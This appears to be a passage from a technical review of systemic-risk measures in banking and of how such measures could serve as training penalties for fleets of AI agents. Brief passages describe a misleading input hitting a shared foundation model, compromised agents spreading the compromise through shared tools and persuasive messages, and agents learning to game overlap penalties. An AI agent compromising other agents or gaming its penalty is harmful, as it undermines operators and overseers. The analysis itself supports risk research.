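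In the two-asset example this works well. Let one agent put 60% in the first asset and 40% in the second, and let the other do the opposite. Each now survives a loss of 20 on its smaller holding and fails only if its larger holding loses 20 or if both assets have a loss. Each agent fails 2.8% of the time and both fail 1% of the time, which is at least as good on every measure as anything in the first table. A penalty on individual failure would also lead the agents to uneven splits, but it would give them no reason to favor different assets. If they favored the same one, both would fail 2.8% of the time. Even a tiny penalty on joint failure would be enough to make them favor different assets. The example makes the idea look better than it would in most settings, because it has only two sizes of loss and a sharp line between survival and failure. In general, an agent will lose some of the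 benefit of diversifying by being different.

Penalizing similarity has another advantage when there are many agents. If 100 agents have the same portfolio, changing one agent's portfolio would barely affect their joint failure, so each agent's difference penalty is close to zero. A penalty on the overlap between an agent's holdings and everyone else's does not vanish in this way, and the trainer can compute it without waiting for a crash. But this penalty targets overlap rather than joint losses, so agents may learn to hold assets that look different but fall together.

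Spreading loans over more borrowers similarly makes each bank less vulnerable but gives defaults more paths to spread. *Understanding Financial Contagion* (Caccioli, 2025) reviews a model by Gai and Kapadia in which banks lend to each other at random. If a bank's capital is a fifth of what it has lent to other banks, and it has split those loans equally among fewer than five borrowers, one default is enough to bring it down. As the average number of links grows, the probability of a large cascade first rises and then falls, while the cascades that do occur keep getting larger. Just before large cascades disappear, they are rare but hit almost the whole system. A network in that range looks the same as a stable one, so a penalty based on how often cascades have occurred would give almost no warning.

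### When everyone obeys the same limit

So far the assets' losses have been given in advance. In markets they depend partly on what the agents do, which economists call endogenous risk. The idea is closely associated with Jon Danielsson, Jean-Pierre Zigrand and Hyun Song Shin. *The Fundamental Principles of Financial Regulation*, which Shin wrote with Brunnermeier and others, states that this risk is greater the more the banks' behaviour has a common driver. Rules that assess banks one at a time leave it out because they treat risk as external.

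Suppose that ten identical banks each own 100 of the same asset and have borrowed 90 to buy it. A rule limits each bank's assets to ten times its capital, and selling a tenth of the banks' combined holdings lowers the price by 0.8%. If the price falls by 1%, each bank has assets of 99 and capital of 9, so it must sell 9 to get back to the limit. If only one bank follows the rule and the others do nothing, the price ends up 1.1% below its starting level, so a supervisor who tested the limit on one bank would find it harmless. If all ten follow it, the first round of sales lowers the price by another 0.7%, which forces further rounds of sales. The price ends up about 2.9% below its starting level, and each bank has sold almost a quarter of its holdings.

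Caccioli reports the same pattern in network models. Banks that sell early to keep their leverage (the ratio of assets to capital) on target make the system less stable than banks that do nothing until they fail, and the system becomes less stable the more aggressively they pursue the target. Limits on Value-at-Risk add a cycle of booms and busts. When volatility is low, measured risk is low, so banks borrow and buy more, which keeps prices rising and volatility low. When volatility rises, the same limits force banks to sell.

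In simulations by Aymanns and others that Caccioli describes, limits tied to recent volatility can still work well when the banking system is small and has little debt, because its trades then barely affect prices. When the system is large and heavily indebted, they destabilise it, and constant leverage works better. Giving the banks more time to adjust helps most.

### When the limit is the contribution measure

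A charge or limit on a bank's contribution to systemic risk can become the common driver. Suppose each agent must keep its MES at or below 2. If the market loses 2% on its worst days, an agent can hold 100 worth of the market portfolio. If the estimated loss on the worst days rises to 4% after a turbulent month, every agent that holds this much has to sell half of it. A charge also leads to sales once it exceeds the profit from holding the assets. ΔCoVaR also tends to rise for everyone when the market becomes more volatile, and SRISK rises when share prices fall because the firms' capital is then worth less. Charging each bank for its percentage of the total would avoid this, since the percentages cannot all rise at once, but such charges have the weaknesses of relative scores.

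Brunnermeier and colleagues propose that regulators multiply each bank's ordinary capital requirement by a factor that rises when credit and leverage grow faster than a long-run target. Banks would then build up capital during a boom, when measured risk is deceptively low, and could draw on it when prices fall.

A trainer can calculate the penalty from the outcome of the whole episode instead of a running estimate of risk. In the example with ten banks, suppose that one bank breaks the limit and keeps its assets. The price then falls by about 2.5% instead of 2.9%, and the other nine banks keep about 2.8 more capital in total. A difference penalty on the system's lost capital, with keeping the assets as the reference action, penalizes the bank for the extra loss it causes the others if it sells. When rerunning the episode with the reference action, the trainer has to let the other banks react,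 because most of the harm comes through their forced sales. The episode also has to include the next shock, because the bank that kept its assets now has assets of about 13 times its capital and is more likely to fail in that shock.

Penalties from a fixed set of simulated crises do not rise and fall with the market. But agents that all train on the same crises may converge on whatever does well in them, a problem that also arises when supervisors publish their stress-test models.

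### Agents built on one model

Agents can also share the program that makes their decisions. A foundation model is a large model that many different applications use, and Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, study fleets of agents that all run on one. A bad update, or an input that misleads the model, can then affect them all at once. The paper writes the harm done by agent k as

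Lₖ = aₖ · M · B + ξₖ

Here B equals 1 if a common shock occurs, which has probability p, and 0 otherwise. M is the size of the shock, and aₖ is agent k's exposure to it, which averages 1 across the fleet. The last term, ξₖ, is harm from the agent's own mistakes. It has the same distribution for every agent, with mean μ and finite variance, and is independent of the other agents' mistakes and of the common shock.

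As the fleet grows, the agents' own mistakes average out to μ, but the shock does not average out. If p is no larger than α, the worst α of cases include every shock, and the expected shortfall of the average harm per agent approaches

M · p / α + μ

With M = 1, p = 3%, α = 5% and μ = 0.15, this floor is 0.6 + 0.15 = 0.75, while the average harm is 0.18. In a simulation with 2,048 agents, the expected shortfall was 0.752. Without the common shock, the expected shortfall would fall towards 0.15 as the fleet grew.

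Bank economists know this result from loan portfolios, where a recession is the common shock. Nagaraj and Lee's parameters are illustrative, and they say that estimating real ones is largely an unsolved problem, because an operator may have had only one fleet-wide failure, or none. So the theorem establishes that a floor exists but not how high it is for any real fleet.

Adding models can lower the floor, even though adding agents does not. Suppose half the fleet moves to a second model, and each model has an independent 3% probability of a fault. With the same numbers, the expected shortfall falls to about 0.66, or to about 0.32 with ten models in equal use. The independence assumption is optimistic for models trained on much the same data.

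Nagaraj and Lee also show that agents can create a common risk by reacting to each other, even when they run on entirely different models. Each agent's harm now includes a fraction λ of the average harm done by the others, which multiplies the fleet's average harm by 1/(1 − λ). If λ is 0.1 in normal times but 0.6 in the 3% of cases when conditions are bad, the fleet's average harm rises from 0.167 in normal times to 0.375 in bad conditions, although no shock hits the agents directly. The expected shortfall in the worst 5% of cases is 0.292, against an average of 0.173 across all cases.

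This depends on λ rising under stress, which Nagaraj and Lee call a conjecture. The experiment they cite, by Hansen and Lee (2025), did not test it. In that experiment, language models did a task first given to finance professionals, and they generally followed the crowd less than the professionals had. But the models began to follow it when they were instructed to maximise profit and following others was profitable. An operator may therefore be able to change λ with a few words in the instructions.

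The fallacy of composition also applies to the links between agents. In another of Nagaraj and Lee's models, a compromised agent can compromise others through shared tools and passwords, or by persuading them with a plausible message. If it compromises an average of 0.8 others by the first route and 0.4 by the second, neither route alone can sustain a large outbreak. Together they total 1.2, above the threshold of 1, and a large outbreak then hits 31% of the fleet. The figures can be added only if an agent that has been persuaded goes on to compromise others by both routes. Caccioli describes a similar result for Austrian banks. Losses from defaults on loans between banks and losses from shared investments each caused little contagion alone, but together they could destabilise the system if the banks' investments were similar enough.

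### Who pays for a shared fault

In the example with one foundation model, every agent's MES is 0.75. An agent that switches to a model with an equally likely but independent fault still causes an average harm of 0.18, but its MES falls to about 0.18 because its fault rarely coincides with the others'. Losses in this example add up and one agent is a small part of the fleet, so this drop matches the fall in the fleet's expected shortfall and gives the agent the right incentive. The drop shrinks as others switch to the same alternative, which encourages agents to spread out across models.

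No agent can make the shared fault less likely, but the company that supplies the model can. A penalty on the agents gives the supplier an incentive to do so only if the agents can switch suppliers. A difference penalty for the supplier, with a fault-free model as the reference action, would be 0.6 for each agent that uses the model. The agents' penalties already include the same 0.6, so the fault is penalized twice, but both sides need the incentive because either can prevent the loss.

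In *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, a report for the European Systemic Risk Board, Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) want both providers and users of AI to bear appropriate risk. They list similar models and dependence on a few providers among the features of AI that can worsen systemic risk. They also point out that financial supervisors have no authority over the main developers of AI. A supervisor may therefore be able to charge only the banks, even where charging the supplier would do more good.

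A trainer, by contrast, can penalize the shared policy directly. Users still need a separate penalty because they decide how much an agent may do without approval. Nagaraj and Lee consider irreversible harm, such as a payment that cannot be recalled. They assume that checks come too late to stop it, so in their model the floor falls only if the agents lose the dangerous ability or fewer of them are exposed to the shared fault. In their example, the floor is 0.304 if the whole fleet is exposed and 0.157 if half of it is. A supplier can limit exposure by giving an update to a few agents first, and a user can do so by allowing only some agents to make large payments.

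The harm may also spread to agents without the fault. Brunnermeier and colleagues observe that when a bank fails, lenders start to doubt other banks that seem similar. The failure of Glitnir in Iceland quickly led to the collapse of the country's other two large banks, whereas the failure of Barings, which a single trader had ruined, caused much less alarm. Cecchetti and colleagues warn of runs when users discover flaws in AI systems they do not understand. If such runs occur, a fault in one model could drive customers away from firms that use a different one, and a penalty that counts only the faulty agents' losses would be too small.

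## Statistical studies: how well the measures can be estimated

In the examples so far, every probability and loss was known. A regulator or trainer has to estimate them, and systemic-risk measures depend on the rarest part of the data. A sample of 1,000 observations has only ten in its worst 1%.

### How many bad cases it takes

Suppose a trainer wants to know which of two agents loses more, on average, in the system's worst cases. Each agent's losses in those cases have a standard deviation of σ, and the trainer has n cases for each agent, with independent errors. The standard error of the difference, which is the typical size of the error in it, is then

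σ · √(2/n)

By the usual convention, a difference counts as real if it is about twice its standard error. For a difference of a tenth of σ, this requires

n = 2 · (2 / 0.1)² = 800

With a 1% tail, getting 800 cases for each agent takes 80,000 observations, or about 320 years of daily share prices. Even then, the test would detect the difference only about half the time, because the estimate is as likely to fall below the true difference as above it. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 1,570 cases for each agent, or 157,000 observations.

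The errors are rarely independent. Two agents' losses in the same crisis usually move together, so the shared part cancels when the trainer subtracts one from the other. If the correlation is 0.8, 160 cases are enough instead of 800. But bad days also cluster, and ten bad days in one month contain less information than ten separate crises.

Financial economists need less data because they fit a model to all days, including calm ones, and use it to estimate the tail. Hurlin, Laurent and colleagues (2017), in *Risk measure inference*, tested this approach on simulated data with 1,000 to 2,000 daily returns. When one firm's Value-at-Risk was 5% higher than another's, their test detected the difference more than half the time. It was worse at detecting differences in correlation with the market than differences in volatility. This weakness matters because the correlation is what makes a firm's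 risk systemic. The approach also works only if calm days are a good guide to crises.

### Telling banks apart

Hurlin and colleagues applied their test to data from 2000 to 2012 on 94 large US financial firms. The test uses a bootstrap, which resamples the data at random many times and repeats the estimate on each sample. The spread of the results shows how much of a difference between two firms could be due to chance.

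They first compared the MES of 16 large banks every Friday. Goldman Sachs was significantly riskier than J.P. Morgan on 8.5% of the days, and J.P. Morgan was significantly riskier on 5.9%. On the remaining days the test found no significant difference. On average, a pair of banks differed significantly on 16.4% of days, and even the banks with the highest MES differed significantly from those with the lowest only 20–25% of the time. These rates are low, given that a test of this kind finds a difference between two equally risky banks about 5% of the time.

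Next they sorted all the firms into groups whose members the test could not distinguish. For MES and ΔCoVaR, the 30 riskiest firms were in a single group on most of the eight dates, and the top group sometimes had 40 firms. ΔCoVaR was especially imprecise. Its highest estimate in the sample was 9.05, with a standard deviation of nearly 4. Even in a simulation where the statistical model was exactly right, the standard deviation averaged more than 40% of the estimate.

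SRISK did much better. In January 2009, one version of the procedure separated all ten of the highest-ranked firms. SRISK depends heavily on a firm's debt and market value, which Hurlin and colleagues could look up instead of estimating. A trainer may know similar quantities, such as an agent's cash or a server's spare capacity, and a penalty that uses them will be less noisy.

The grouping procedure also tends to keep firms with very noisy estimates in the top group, because a firm leaves that group only if the data show that it is safer. In June 2008 the insurer Ambac had a higher estimated MES than Principal Financial but was in a lower group. Treating uncertainty as risk is a sensible precaution for a regulator, but a penalty based on such groups would partly punish agents for being hard to measure.

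### How reliable a measure has to be

A poor measure may still be better than none. Danielsson, James and colleagues (2015), in *Can We Prove a Bank Guilty of Creating Systemic Risk?*, work out how reliable a measure must be before a regulator should use it to single out banks. The regulator can require extra capital from every bank, which prevents crises but is expensive, or only from banks that the measure identifies as risky beyond a reasonable doubt. If the measure identifies a fraction φ of the risky banks, the second policy costs

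(1 − φ) · χ + φ · ψ · κ

where χ is the expected cost of crises, κ is the cost of extra capital for all banks, and ψ is the fraction of banks that are risky. Using estimates from the Basel Committee, Danielsson and colleagues set χ at 2.64% of economic output a year and κ at 0.72%, and they assume that a tenth of banks are risky. Targeting is then the cheaper policy if φ is at least 75%.

The study measured φ on daily returns of the 200 largest US financial firms from 1974 to 2012, estimating each measure over five years at a time. The value of φ was 39% for MES and 6% for CoVaR. Putting these figures into the formula gives the following costs.

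| Policy | Yearly cost, % of output |
|---|---|
| No extra capital | 2.64 |
| Extra capital for banks identified by CoVaR | 2.49 |
| Extra capital for banks identified by MES | 1.64 |
| Extra capital for all banks | 0.72 |

Targeting banks with MES is better than doing nothing, but it costs more than twice as much as treating all banks alike. This result depends on how much crises cost. If they do no lasting damage, χ is 0.8%, the required reliability drops to 11%, and MES is reliable enough.

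The standard of proof is strict because banks can go to court. The insurer MetLife was suing US regulators at the time over its designation as systemically important. A trainer doesn't have to prove anything to an agent and can use the best estimate available, so the 39% and 6% figures understate how useful the measures are for training. But the comparison with a uniform policy still matters, because if individual penalties are very unreliable, it may be better to require the same safety measure of every agent.

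Danielsson and colleagues count only estimation error. They assume that both measures are the right ones and that the regulator applies them correctly.

### How much depends on the settings

Pasieczna-Dixit (2025), in *How reliable are systemic risk measures?*, drops part of that assumption. The study covers 47 banks under the supervision of the European Central Bank, with share prices from 2000 to 2021. For each day, it simulates 20,000 possible returns for the next day and calculates MES and ΔCoVaR from them. It repeats this with 24 combinations of settings, all of which an analyst might reasonably choose:

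- the returns follow a normal distribution or one with more extreme values;
- the simulation uses the correlations between all banks, or only each bank's correlation with the market;
- all past days count equally, or recent days count more;
- the history covers 125, 250 or 500 trading days.

When the tail was the worst 5% of days, the gap between the highest and lowest of the 24 results was 68% of their average for MES and 85% for ΔCoVaR. For the worst 1%, the gaps were 114% and 185%. The length of the history usually mattered most, and the gaps tended to widen just after turbulent periods, when turbulent days still make up most of a short history but not of a long one.

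Such gaps change which banks look dangerous. Pasieczna-Dixit sorted the banks into six equal classes by risk. On 30 May 2018, Société Générale's MES could place it in any class from the second-lowest to the highest, and its ΔCoVaR could place it in any of the six.

The gap compares the highest and lowest of 24 results, so a single odd setting can distort it, and the normal distribution is a questionable choice for extreme losses. Fixing the distribution and the treatment of correlations leaves six combinations and reduces the gaps for the worst 5% to between 35% and 56%. These gaps are still large, and no length of history is obviously correct.

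Some of the gap for ΔCoVaR at 1% is probably sampling error, because each of its thresholds comes from 200 simulated days, and the worst 1% of those is two days. But MES at 5% averages over 1,000 simulated days, so nearly all of its 68% gap must come from the settings, and simulating more days would not reduce it.

### What the measures pick up

Even unlimited data would not show which measure is right. Benoit and colleagues point out that nobody can observe a firm's contribution to systemic risk after the event, so the estimates cannot be checked against it. They instead compare the measures with each other and with simpler quantities across 94 large US financial firms.

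The measures disagree widely. Their three top-ten lists had no firm in common on 1,263 of 2,767 days by the paper's count, which is 46% rather than the "most days" stated in the paper's introduction. On average, the lists for MES and ΔCoVaR shared 43% of their firms, MES and SRISK 19%, and SRISK and ΔCoVaR 10%. Two lists of ten drawn at random from 94 firms would share about 11%.

Instability does not explain this, since each measure's ranking barely changed from one day to the next, with rank correlations of 91% to 98%. This stability is only weak evidence of accuracy, because two consecutive estimates share almost all of their data and therefore most of their errors.

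The measures disagree because each mostly tracks a different familiar quantity. In comparisons between firms from 2008 to 2010, market beta explained 95% of the variation in MES, and total debt explained 83% of the variation in SRISK. No single quantity explained more than 32% of the variation in ΔCoVaR. But for any one firm, its own Value-at-Risk explained all of the variation in ΔCoVaR over time, because the estimation method multiplies the firm's Value-at-Risk by a slope that stays the same over the whole sample.

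Because of that last result, if a trainer estimates the slope once and then penalises an agent's ΔCoVaR, the agent can lower its penalty only by lowering its own risk. It would get no credit for becoming less connected to the others until the trainer estimated the slope again. In effect, the trainer would be penalising individual failure, and that kind of penalty led both agents to the same portfolio in the two-asset example.

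A bank can lower its ΔCoVaR by taking more risk of its own, and more data would not prevent this. Löffler and Raupach found the effect using exact formulas or very large simulations, deliberately leaving out estimation error, and it remained when they allowed for more extreme returns and changing volatility. MES did much better in the same tests without contagion, rising with a bank's own risk, its exposure to the market and its size under all but implausible conditions.

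The 30% drop in their example is smaller than the 40% standard deviation that Hurlin and colleagues found, so a regulator who looked at a single estimate could easily miss it. A learning agent might not miss it, because training averages over many estimates, which reduces the random errors but not the 30% drop.

### Evidence that the measures work

The strongest evidence for the measures comes from Acharya and colleagues, who tested them on US data from 1927 to 2023. They identified 16 periods of financial stress, from the Great Depression to the bank failures of 2023. For each firm, they calculated the measures from up to ten years of weekly returns before a stress period and compared them with what happened to the firm during that period. Their main test covers 2,241 financial firms since 1959, including 777 banks.

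Banks with higher scores on any of the measures had lower share returns in the stress period that followed, and usually more volatile ones. This held after Acharya and colleagues controlled for size and capital. A ΔCoVaR one percentage point higher was also associated with loan growth about 1.4 points lower per quarter. A fall in lending is one way a banking crisis harms everyone else.

Among financial firms other than banks, those with a higher ΔCoVaR had less volatile shares during stress, and MES did not predict returns.

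In a separate test, Acharya and colleagues examined which of 1,131 banks would fail within a year, and 51 did. The table gives the probability that a bank about to fail has a worse score than one that is not, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Measure | Score for predicting failure |
|---|---|
| SRISK relative to market value | 0.911 |
| Debt relative to market value (leverage) | 0.887 |
| Capital relative to assets, from the accounts | 0.815 |
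| Exposure-ΔCoVaR | 0.676 |
| MES | 0.647 |
| ΔCoVaR | 0.571 |

SRISK is an excellent predictor, but leverage alone is nearly as good. The measures that use only share prices are much weaker on their own, though they add some information to accounting data. A model by Correia, Luck and Verner that uses profits, funding and growth scored 0.841 on nearly the same sample. Adding ΔCoVaR raised the score to 0.859, and adding MES raised it to 0.885.

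The evidence from before 1959 supports the same conclusion but is limited. It covers 59 firms, only 17 of them banks, and Acharya and colleagues could calculate SRISK for just eight.

### Useful on average, unreliable one by one

These results are compatible with those of Hurlin and colleagues because the two studies test different things. A regression on thousands of firms can detect a weak relationship with great confidence. In the test on share returns, which had 6,436 observations, adding ΔCoVaR raised the proportion of variation explained from 0.6% to 1.1%. This is clear evidence of a relationship, but we can infer little from it about any particular bank.

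An example shows how both can be true. Suppose that firms' true scores have a standard deviation of 1 and that the estimates have independent errors with the same standard deviation. The fifth of firms with the highest estimates will then have true scores about two standard deviations above those of the fifth with the lowest, on average. This would be very useful to a regulator deciding which firms to examine first. But the estimates will put two randomly chosen firms in the wrong order 25% of the time, and two firms whose true scores differ by half a standard deviation 36% of the time.

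The rarity of failures makes individual judgements even harder. Each of the 51 failing banks counts as "about to fail" for at most four quarters, so only about 200 of the 33,250 quarterly observations are in that category. A threshold that caught 80% of them and wrongly flagged 10% of the rest would be right in only about one flag in 21.

Predicting which banks will suffer also doesn't identify which of them are responsible. The results on lending help a little with that question, but they don't show that a bank with a high score made other banks fail. Banks also had no reason to manage their MES or ΔCoVaR for nearly all of this period, so the results don't show whether the relationships would hold if banks were charged based on these measures.

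### From estimates to rewards

In training, noise in the measure becomes noise in the reward. Suppose a trainer estimates C's difference penalty, whose true value is 6, from batches of 200 runs. It reruns each batch without C but with the same random events. The results differ only in the runs where C fails, and each failure adds 20 to the system's losses. The trainer divides the total added loss by 20, the number of runs in the worst 10%, so the estimated penalty is roughly the number of runs in which C failed.

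That number averages 6, with a standard deviation of 2.4. In 28% of batches it is 4 or less, so making C safe at a cost of 5 looks like a waste. The trainer needs about 4,700 runs to get a standard error small enough to tell 6 from 5. The 194 or so runs in each batch where C does not fail add nothing to the estimate.

If the runs without C used fresh random events instead of the same ones as the runs with C, the standard deviation would be about 4.4, and the trainer would need more than three times as many runs for the same accuracy.

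Noise of this kind slows training but doesn't misdirect it, as long as the penalty is proportional to an estimate that is right on average. Policies change in small steps, so the errors cancel over many batches. Cut-offs bias the penalty. If an agent's true penalty is zero, the estimates have a standard deviation of 1, and the trainer counts negative estimates as zero, the agent's average penalty is 0.4, and it doubles if the noise doubles. Risk classes cause similar distortions for agents near a boundary. Trainers who use noisy estimates should therefore avoid cut-offs and risk classes, even though both suit regulators who need a clear decision.

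### Simulated and historical crises

A simulator can produce as many crises as the trainer needs. The trainer can also start runs in a crisis and weight the results by how likely that crisis is, which avoids using most of the computation on calm runs. In the example, one run of the third state with C and one without it would give the exact difference in losses, 20.

But the trainer still has to supply the probability of that state. Suppose the true probability is 3%, but the trainer's model uses 2%. C's estimated penalty is then 4 instead of 6. With a million simulated runs, the estimate would be 4.0 with almost no sampling error, and C would learn that safety is not worth 5. With the right probability, C would eventually have learned that safety is worth 5, even from noisy estimates based on batches of 200 runs.

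Simulation reduces the need for real data but does not remove it, because the trainer needs about 1,200 observations of the real system to tell a probability of 3% from one of 2%. The trainer also has to know how C's failure spreads to A and B, which is harder to estimate because real data might show it only in the few cases where C fails.

Pasieczna-Dixit recommends reporting the range of results along with the average, and suggests calculating each bank's measure under pessimistic, average and optimistic assumptions. A trainer could similarly vary the simulator's settings during training, so that the agents do not adapt to one set of assumptions. This protects only against errors within the range the trainer tries.

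Both simulated and historical data go out of date as the agents learn, because losses recorded under old policies, and any simulator fitted to them, reflect how the agents used to behave. The trainer has to choose how much past data to use, like an analyst deciding how many days of share prices to include. A long record reduces noise but mixes in old behaviour, while a short one is current but contains few crises. The trainer can avoid this trade-off for the agents' own behaviour by running new simulations after every update, but this takes more computation, and the model of everything else can still be out of date.

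Failures also become scarcer in the data as C learns to avoid them. If C's failure rate falls from 3% to 0.3%, 55% of batches of 200 runs contain no failures. When C's precautions reduce its reward in every run, training on those batches pushes C to drop the precautions. The trainer then needs ten times as many runs to see the same number of failures, or has to keep starting some runs at the point where C is about to fail.

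## Experiments: simulated economies and trained agents

In a simulated economy, the researcher knows every loan and can rerun every crisis, so most estimation problems disappear. The remaining question is whether charging agents for their contribution to systemic risk changes their behavior. Poledna and Thurner have come closest to testing this, with a tax on loans between banks based on DebtRank, which measures how far one bank's distress spreads through the loan network.

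### A tax on what each loan adds

The simulated economy has 20 banks, 100 firms and 1,300 households. Firms borrow from banks when they lack the cash to pay wages, and a bank that lacks the cash for such a loan borrows it from another bank. When a firm fails, its banks write off what they lent it. If a bank's losses exceed its capital, it fails too, and the banks that lent to it get nothing back, which can start a cascade of failures.

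Before a bank borrows from another bank, it asks the central bank for a quote. The central bank calculates

tax = ζ · max( 0, Σ pᵢ · (V′Rᵢ′ − V·Rᵢ) )

where pᵢ is bank i's probability of default, Rᵢ is its DebtRank and V is the total economic value of the network. V′ and Rᵢ′ are the same quantities with the new loan in place, and the sum runs over all banks. The fraction ζ sets how much of the added expected loss the borrower pays. The borrower adds the tax to each lender's interest rate and takes the cheapest offer.

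Suppose a bank with a 1% probability of default wants to borrow 5 from one of two lenders, each with capital of 10. The first lender owes 8 to a third bank, which also has capital of 10, and the second owes nothing. If the borrower defaults, whichever bank made the loan loses half its capital, but the first lender also passes on distress of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to the third bank. With value measured by capital (the paper uses interbank loans), a loan from the first lender adds 1% × (5 + 4) = 0.09 to the expected loss, and a loan from the second adds 0.05. The full tax is therefore 1.8% of the loan if it comes from the first lender and 1% if it comes from the second.

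In the main simulations ζ is 2%, which would make these taxes 0.036% and 0.02%. Even taxes this small can change which lender a borrower chooses, because interbank interest rates in the model start at 2% and two lenders' offers to the same borrower never differ by more than 0.2 percentage points. The tax steers borrowers towards lenders that owe little themselves, which breaks the chains along which failures spread.

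The example also shows that the full tax includes the lender's own risk, for which lenders already charge interest. If the second loan goes bad, only the lender suffers, so a tax on harm to others would be zero for that loan and 0.8% for the first. By including the lender's own risk, the full tax makes all lending between banks too expensive.

### Effects on cascades and credit

Poledna and Thurner compared three versions of the economy, each run 10,000 times: one with no tax, one with the systemic risk tax, and one with a flat 0.2% tax on every interbank loan. The flat tax raises every lender's offer by the same amount, so it never changes which offer is cheapest.

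| Version | Largest cascades | Volume of interbank lending | Average net loans per bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | All 20 banks | Baseline | 38.4 |
| Flat tax | About the same | Much lower | 32.4 |
| Systemic risk tax, ζ = 2% | Less than half as large | About the same | 25.4 |

With the systemic risk tax, very large losses disappeared, and the remaining losses came mostly from firms that failed. The word "elimination" in the paper's title is too strong, because the tax shortened the cascades but did not end them.

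The effect on credit is also less clear than Poledna and Thurner suggest. The total volume of lending barely changed, but the average bank's net loans fell by a third, about twice as much as under the flat tax. Banks lending to each other might explain why net loans fell more than total lending, since their loans cancel out in the net figures.

When the tax was the full expected loss instead of 2% of it, average losses halved, but the volume of lending also fell by roughly half. Part of the fall in lending is probably due to the tax on losses that lenders bear themselves.

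*DebtRank-transparency* (2013), an earlier paper by the same two researchers, reduced risk in a similar model without using a tax. Banks could see each other's DebtRank, and a rule stopped them from borrowing from risky banks. This spread risk more evenly across the network. The tax is more precise because it depends on the particular loan, so borrowing from the same lender can cost one bank more than another.

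The simulated economy without the tax may overstate systemic risk, and therefore the benefit of the tax. Caccioli notes that researchers typically find little contagion when they fit models of this kind to real interbank networks. The simulation also assumes that lenders recover nothing from a failed bank, which makes cascades larger, though Poledna and Thurner consider this assumption reasonable for short-term loans. However, the simulated banks' DebtRanks resemble those of Austria's 20 largest banks.

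### How far the simulated banks could adapt

The banks respond to the tax only through their choice of lender. They do not learn from experience, and they cannot hide a loan, split into two banks or make their accounts look better before asking for a quote. The simulation shows that taxing contributions to systemic risk can reorganise a network, but it does not test whether banks would find ways to avoid the tax.

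If the banks could learn, they could try to avoid the tax in several ways. The central bank estimates a bank's probability of default from its leverage, which the bank could lower briefly before it borrows. The tax also covers only loans between banks, so banks could turn to other kinds of financial links. Poledna and Thurner expect that a country could gain by staying out of the scheme, so they want it to be global.

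DebtRank itself also ignores any loss beyond a lender's capital. In the three-agent example, C owes A 10, and A's capital is 10. If C borrows another 2 from B, the measured expected loss rises by 0.03 × 2 = 0.06. If C borrows the 2 from A instead, the measured loss doesn't rise, because C's failure would already wipe out A's capital. The tax would therefore encourage C to borrow more from A, the lender it already endangers most, and A's creditors would bear the extra loss.

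Zlatić and colleagues object to taxing individual loans. Banks use this market to even out their cash, often within minutes, and two loans in opposite directions can cancel out, so a tax on the first would be a pointless cost. The formula supports this objection, because a bank pays no tax on a loan that lowers system risk but gets no refund either. A difference penalty would become negative and reward the bank. Zlatić and colleagues also doubt that anyone could identify the risky loans in real time, and they fear that the market would freeze. Poledna and Thurner think the calculation would be trivial even for several thousand banks and compare the quotes to those of an airline reservation system. The simulation cannot settle this disagreement, because its banks get their quotes immediately and always accept the extra step before borrowing.

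### Tracing a crash to single actions

The tax requires a formula for how distress spreads. No such formula exists for agents that run on language models, but a researcher can still rerun the simulation with different actions. *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (Tang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) does this after a crash to work out which actions caused it, but does not train the agents on the results.

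The experiments use three simulations. In the first, ten agents decide whether to work and how much to spend, and the risk is inflation volatility. In the second, ten agents trade ten stock indices, and the risk is market volatility. In the third, 20 agents post and react to posts, and the risk is the spread of their opinions. An extreme event occurs when the risk passes a threshold that experts chose.

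The method treats every action by every agent at every step as a separate player and computes its Shapley value. To find the risk of a group of actions, Tang and colleagues replay those actions and replace all others with safe ones. They then add actions to the group one at a time, in different orders, and average how much risk each one adds. A typical run of the simulated economy contains 338 actions, too many to test every group, so they sample 1,000 random orders, which still requires about 338,000 reruns to explain one event.

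They checked the sampling on runs with four agents and five steps. These runs have only 20 actions, which form about a million groups, so the values can be calculated exactly. They compared the sampled and exact values by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are in the same proportions. With 1,000 sampled orders, the average similarity was at least 0.991 for all five language models in the two simulations they checked. With ten orders, it was as low as 0.66.

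This is good accuracy for 20 actions but does not establish much for 338, where each action accounts for a smaller part of the total and the same sampling error matters more. Cosine similarity also depends mostly on the largest values, which is fine for finding the main culprits, but a penalty would need to be right for the other agents too.

### Is the blame concentrated?

Tang and colleagues conclude that a small subset of agents typically drives extreme events. Their evidence is the Gini coefficient of the agents' contributions, which is 0 if all contributions are equal and close to 1 if one agent accounts for the entire total. It averaged between 0.33 and 0.61, depending on the simulation and the language model.

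These values are not very high. With ten agents, the coefficient would be 0.5 if five agents shared all the blame equally. Chance also produces some concentration. If the contributions were random draws from a normal distribution centred on zero, the coefficient would average about 0.37 for ten agents and 0.39 for 20. In the social network it was between 0.33 and 0.40, which gives no sign of a few dominant agents. The evidence for dominant agents is better in the economy, where the values ranged from 0.46 to 0.61.

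The results on timing are more useful for training agents. In the economy, most of the risk had built up long before the event, with 46% to 79% of the run still to go. A penalty given only at the crash would be a poor guide to actions taken so much earlier. In the market and the social network, the risk came mostly from actions shortly before the event.

### Does removing the blamed actions help?

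Tang and colleagues then replaced the ten actions with the highest Shapley values with safe ones and reran the simulation. In the stock market, this reduced the risk by 51% to 78%, depending on the language model. A rival method that trains a model to predict blame reduced it by 22% to 64%. Two methods that ask a language model to judge the actions did no better than picking actions at random, with results ranging from a 5% reduction in risk to a 9% increase. These results are a reason for caution about using a language model to judge systemic risk in training.

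The Shapley method was less successful elsewhere. In the social network, it did about as well as the trained predictor. In the economy with Qwen-Plus, replacing the three most blamed actions raised the risk by 32%, so training an agent to avoid them would have been counterproductive. Shapley values average over groups of actions that never occurred, so they need not predict the effect of replacing a few actions in the real run.

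Each rerun also keeps the other agents' actions fixed. If one agent's sale led nine others to sell, they still sell in a rerun without the first sale. The method then attributes too much of the harm to the nine and too little to the first agent. In the earlier example of ten banks with the same limit, most of the harm came through such reactions. Letting the agents respond would fix this, but the language models would have to choose new actions in each of the 338,000 reruns.

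Finally, the results depend on the safe actions, which experts chose. The safe action is to work and spend 80% in the economy, to hold in the market, and to do nothing in the social network. If every agent in the market takes the safe action, nobody trades, so the method compares an active market with one that has no trading. A different choice of safe actions could change which behaviour a Shapley penalty favours, but not which behaviour a difference penalty favours, because the Shapley penalty evaluates smaller groups of agents while the others take their safe actions. The test of removing actions cannot reveal a bad choice, since it uses the same safe actions.

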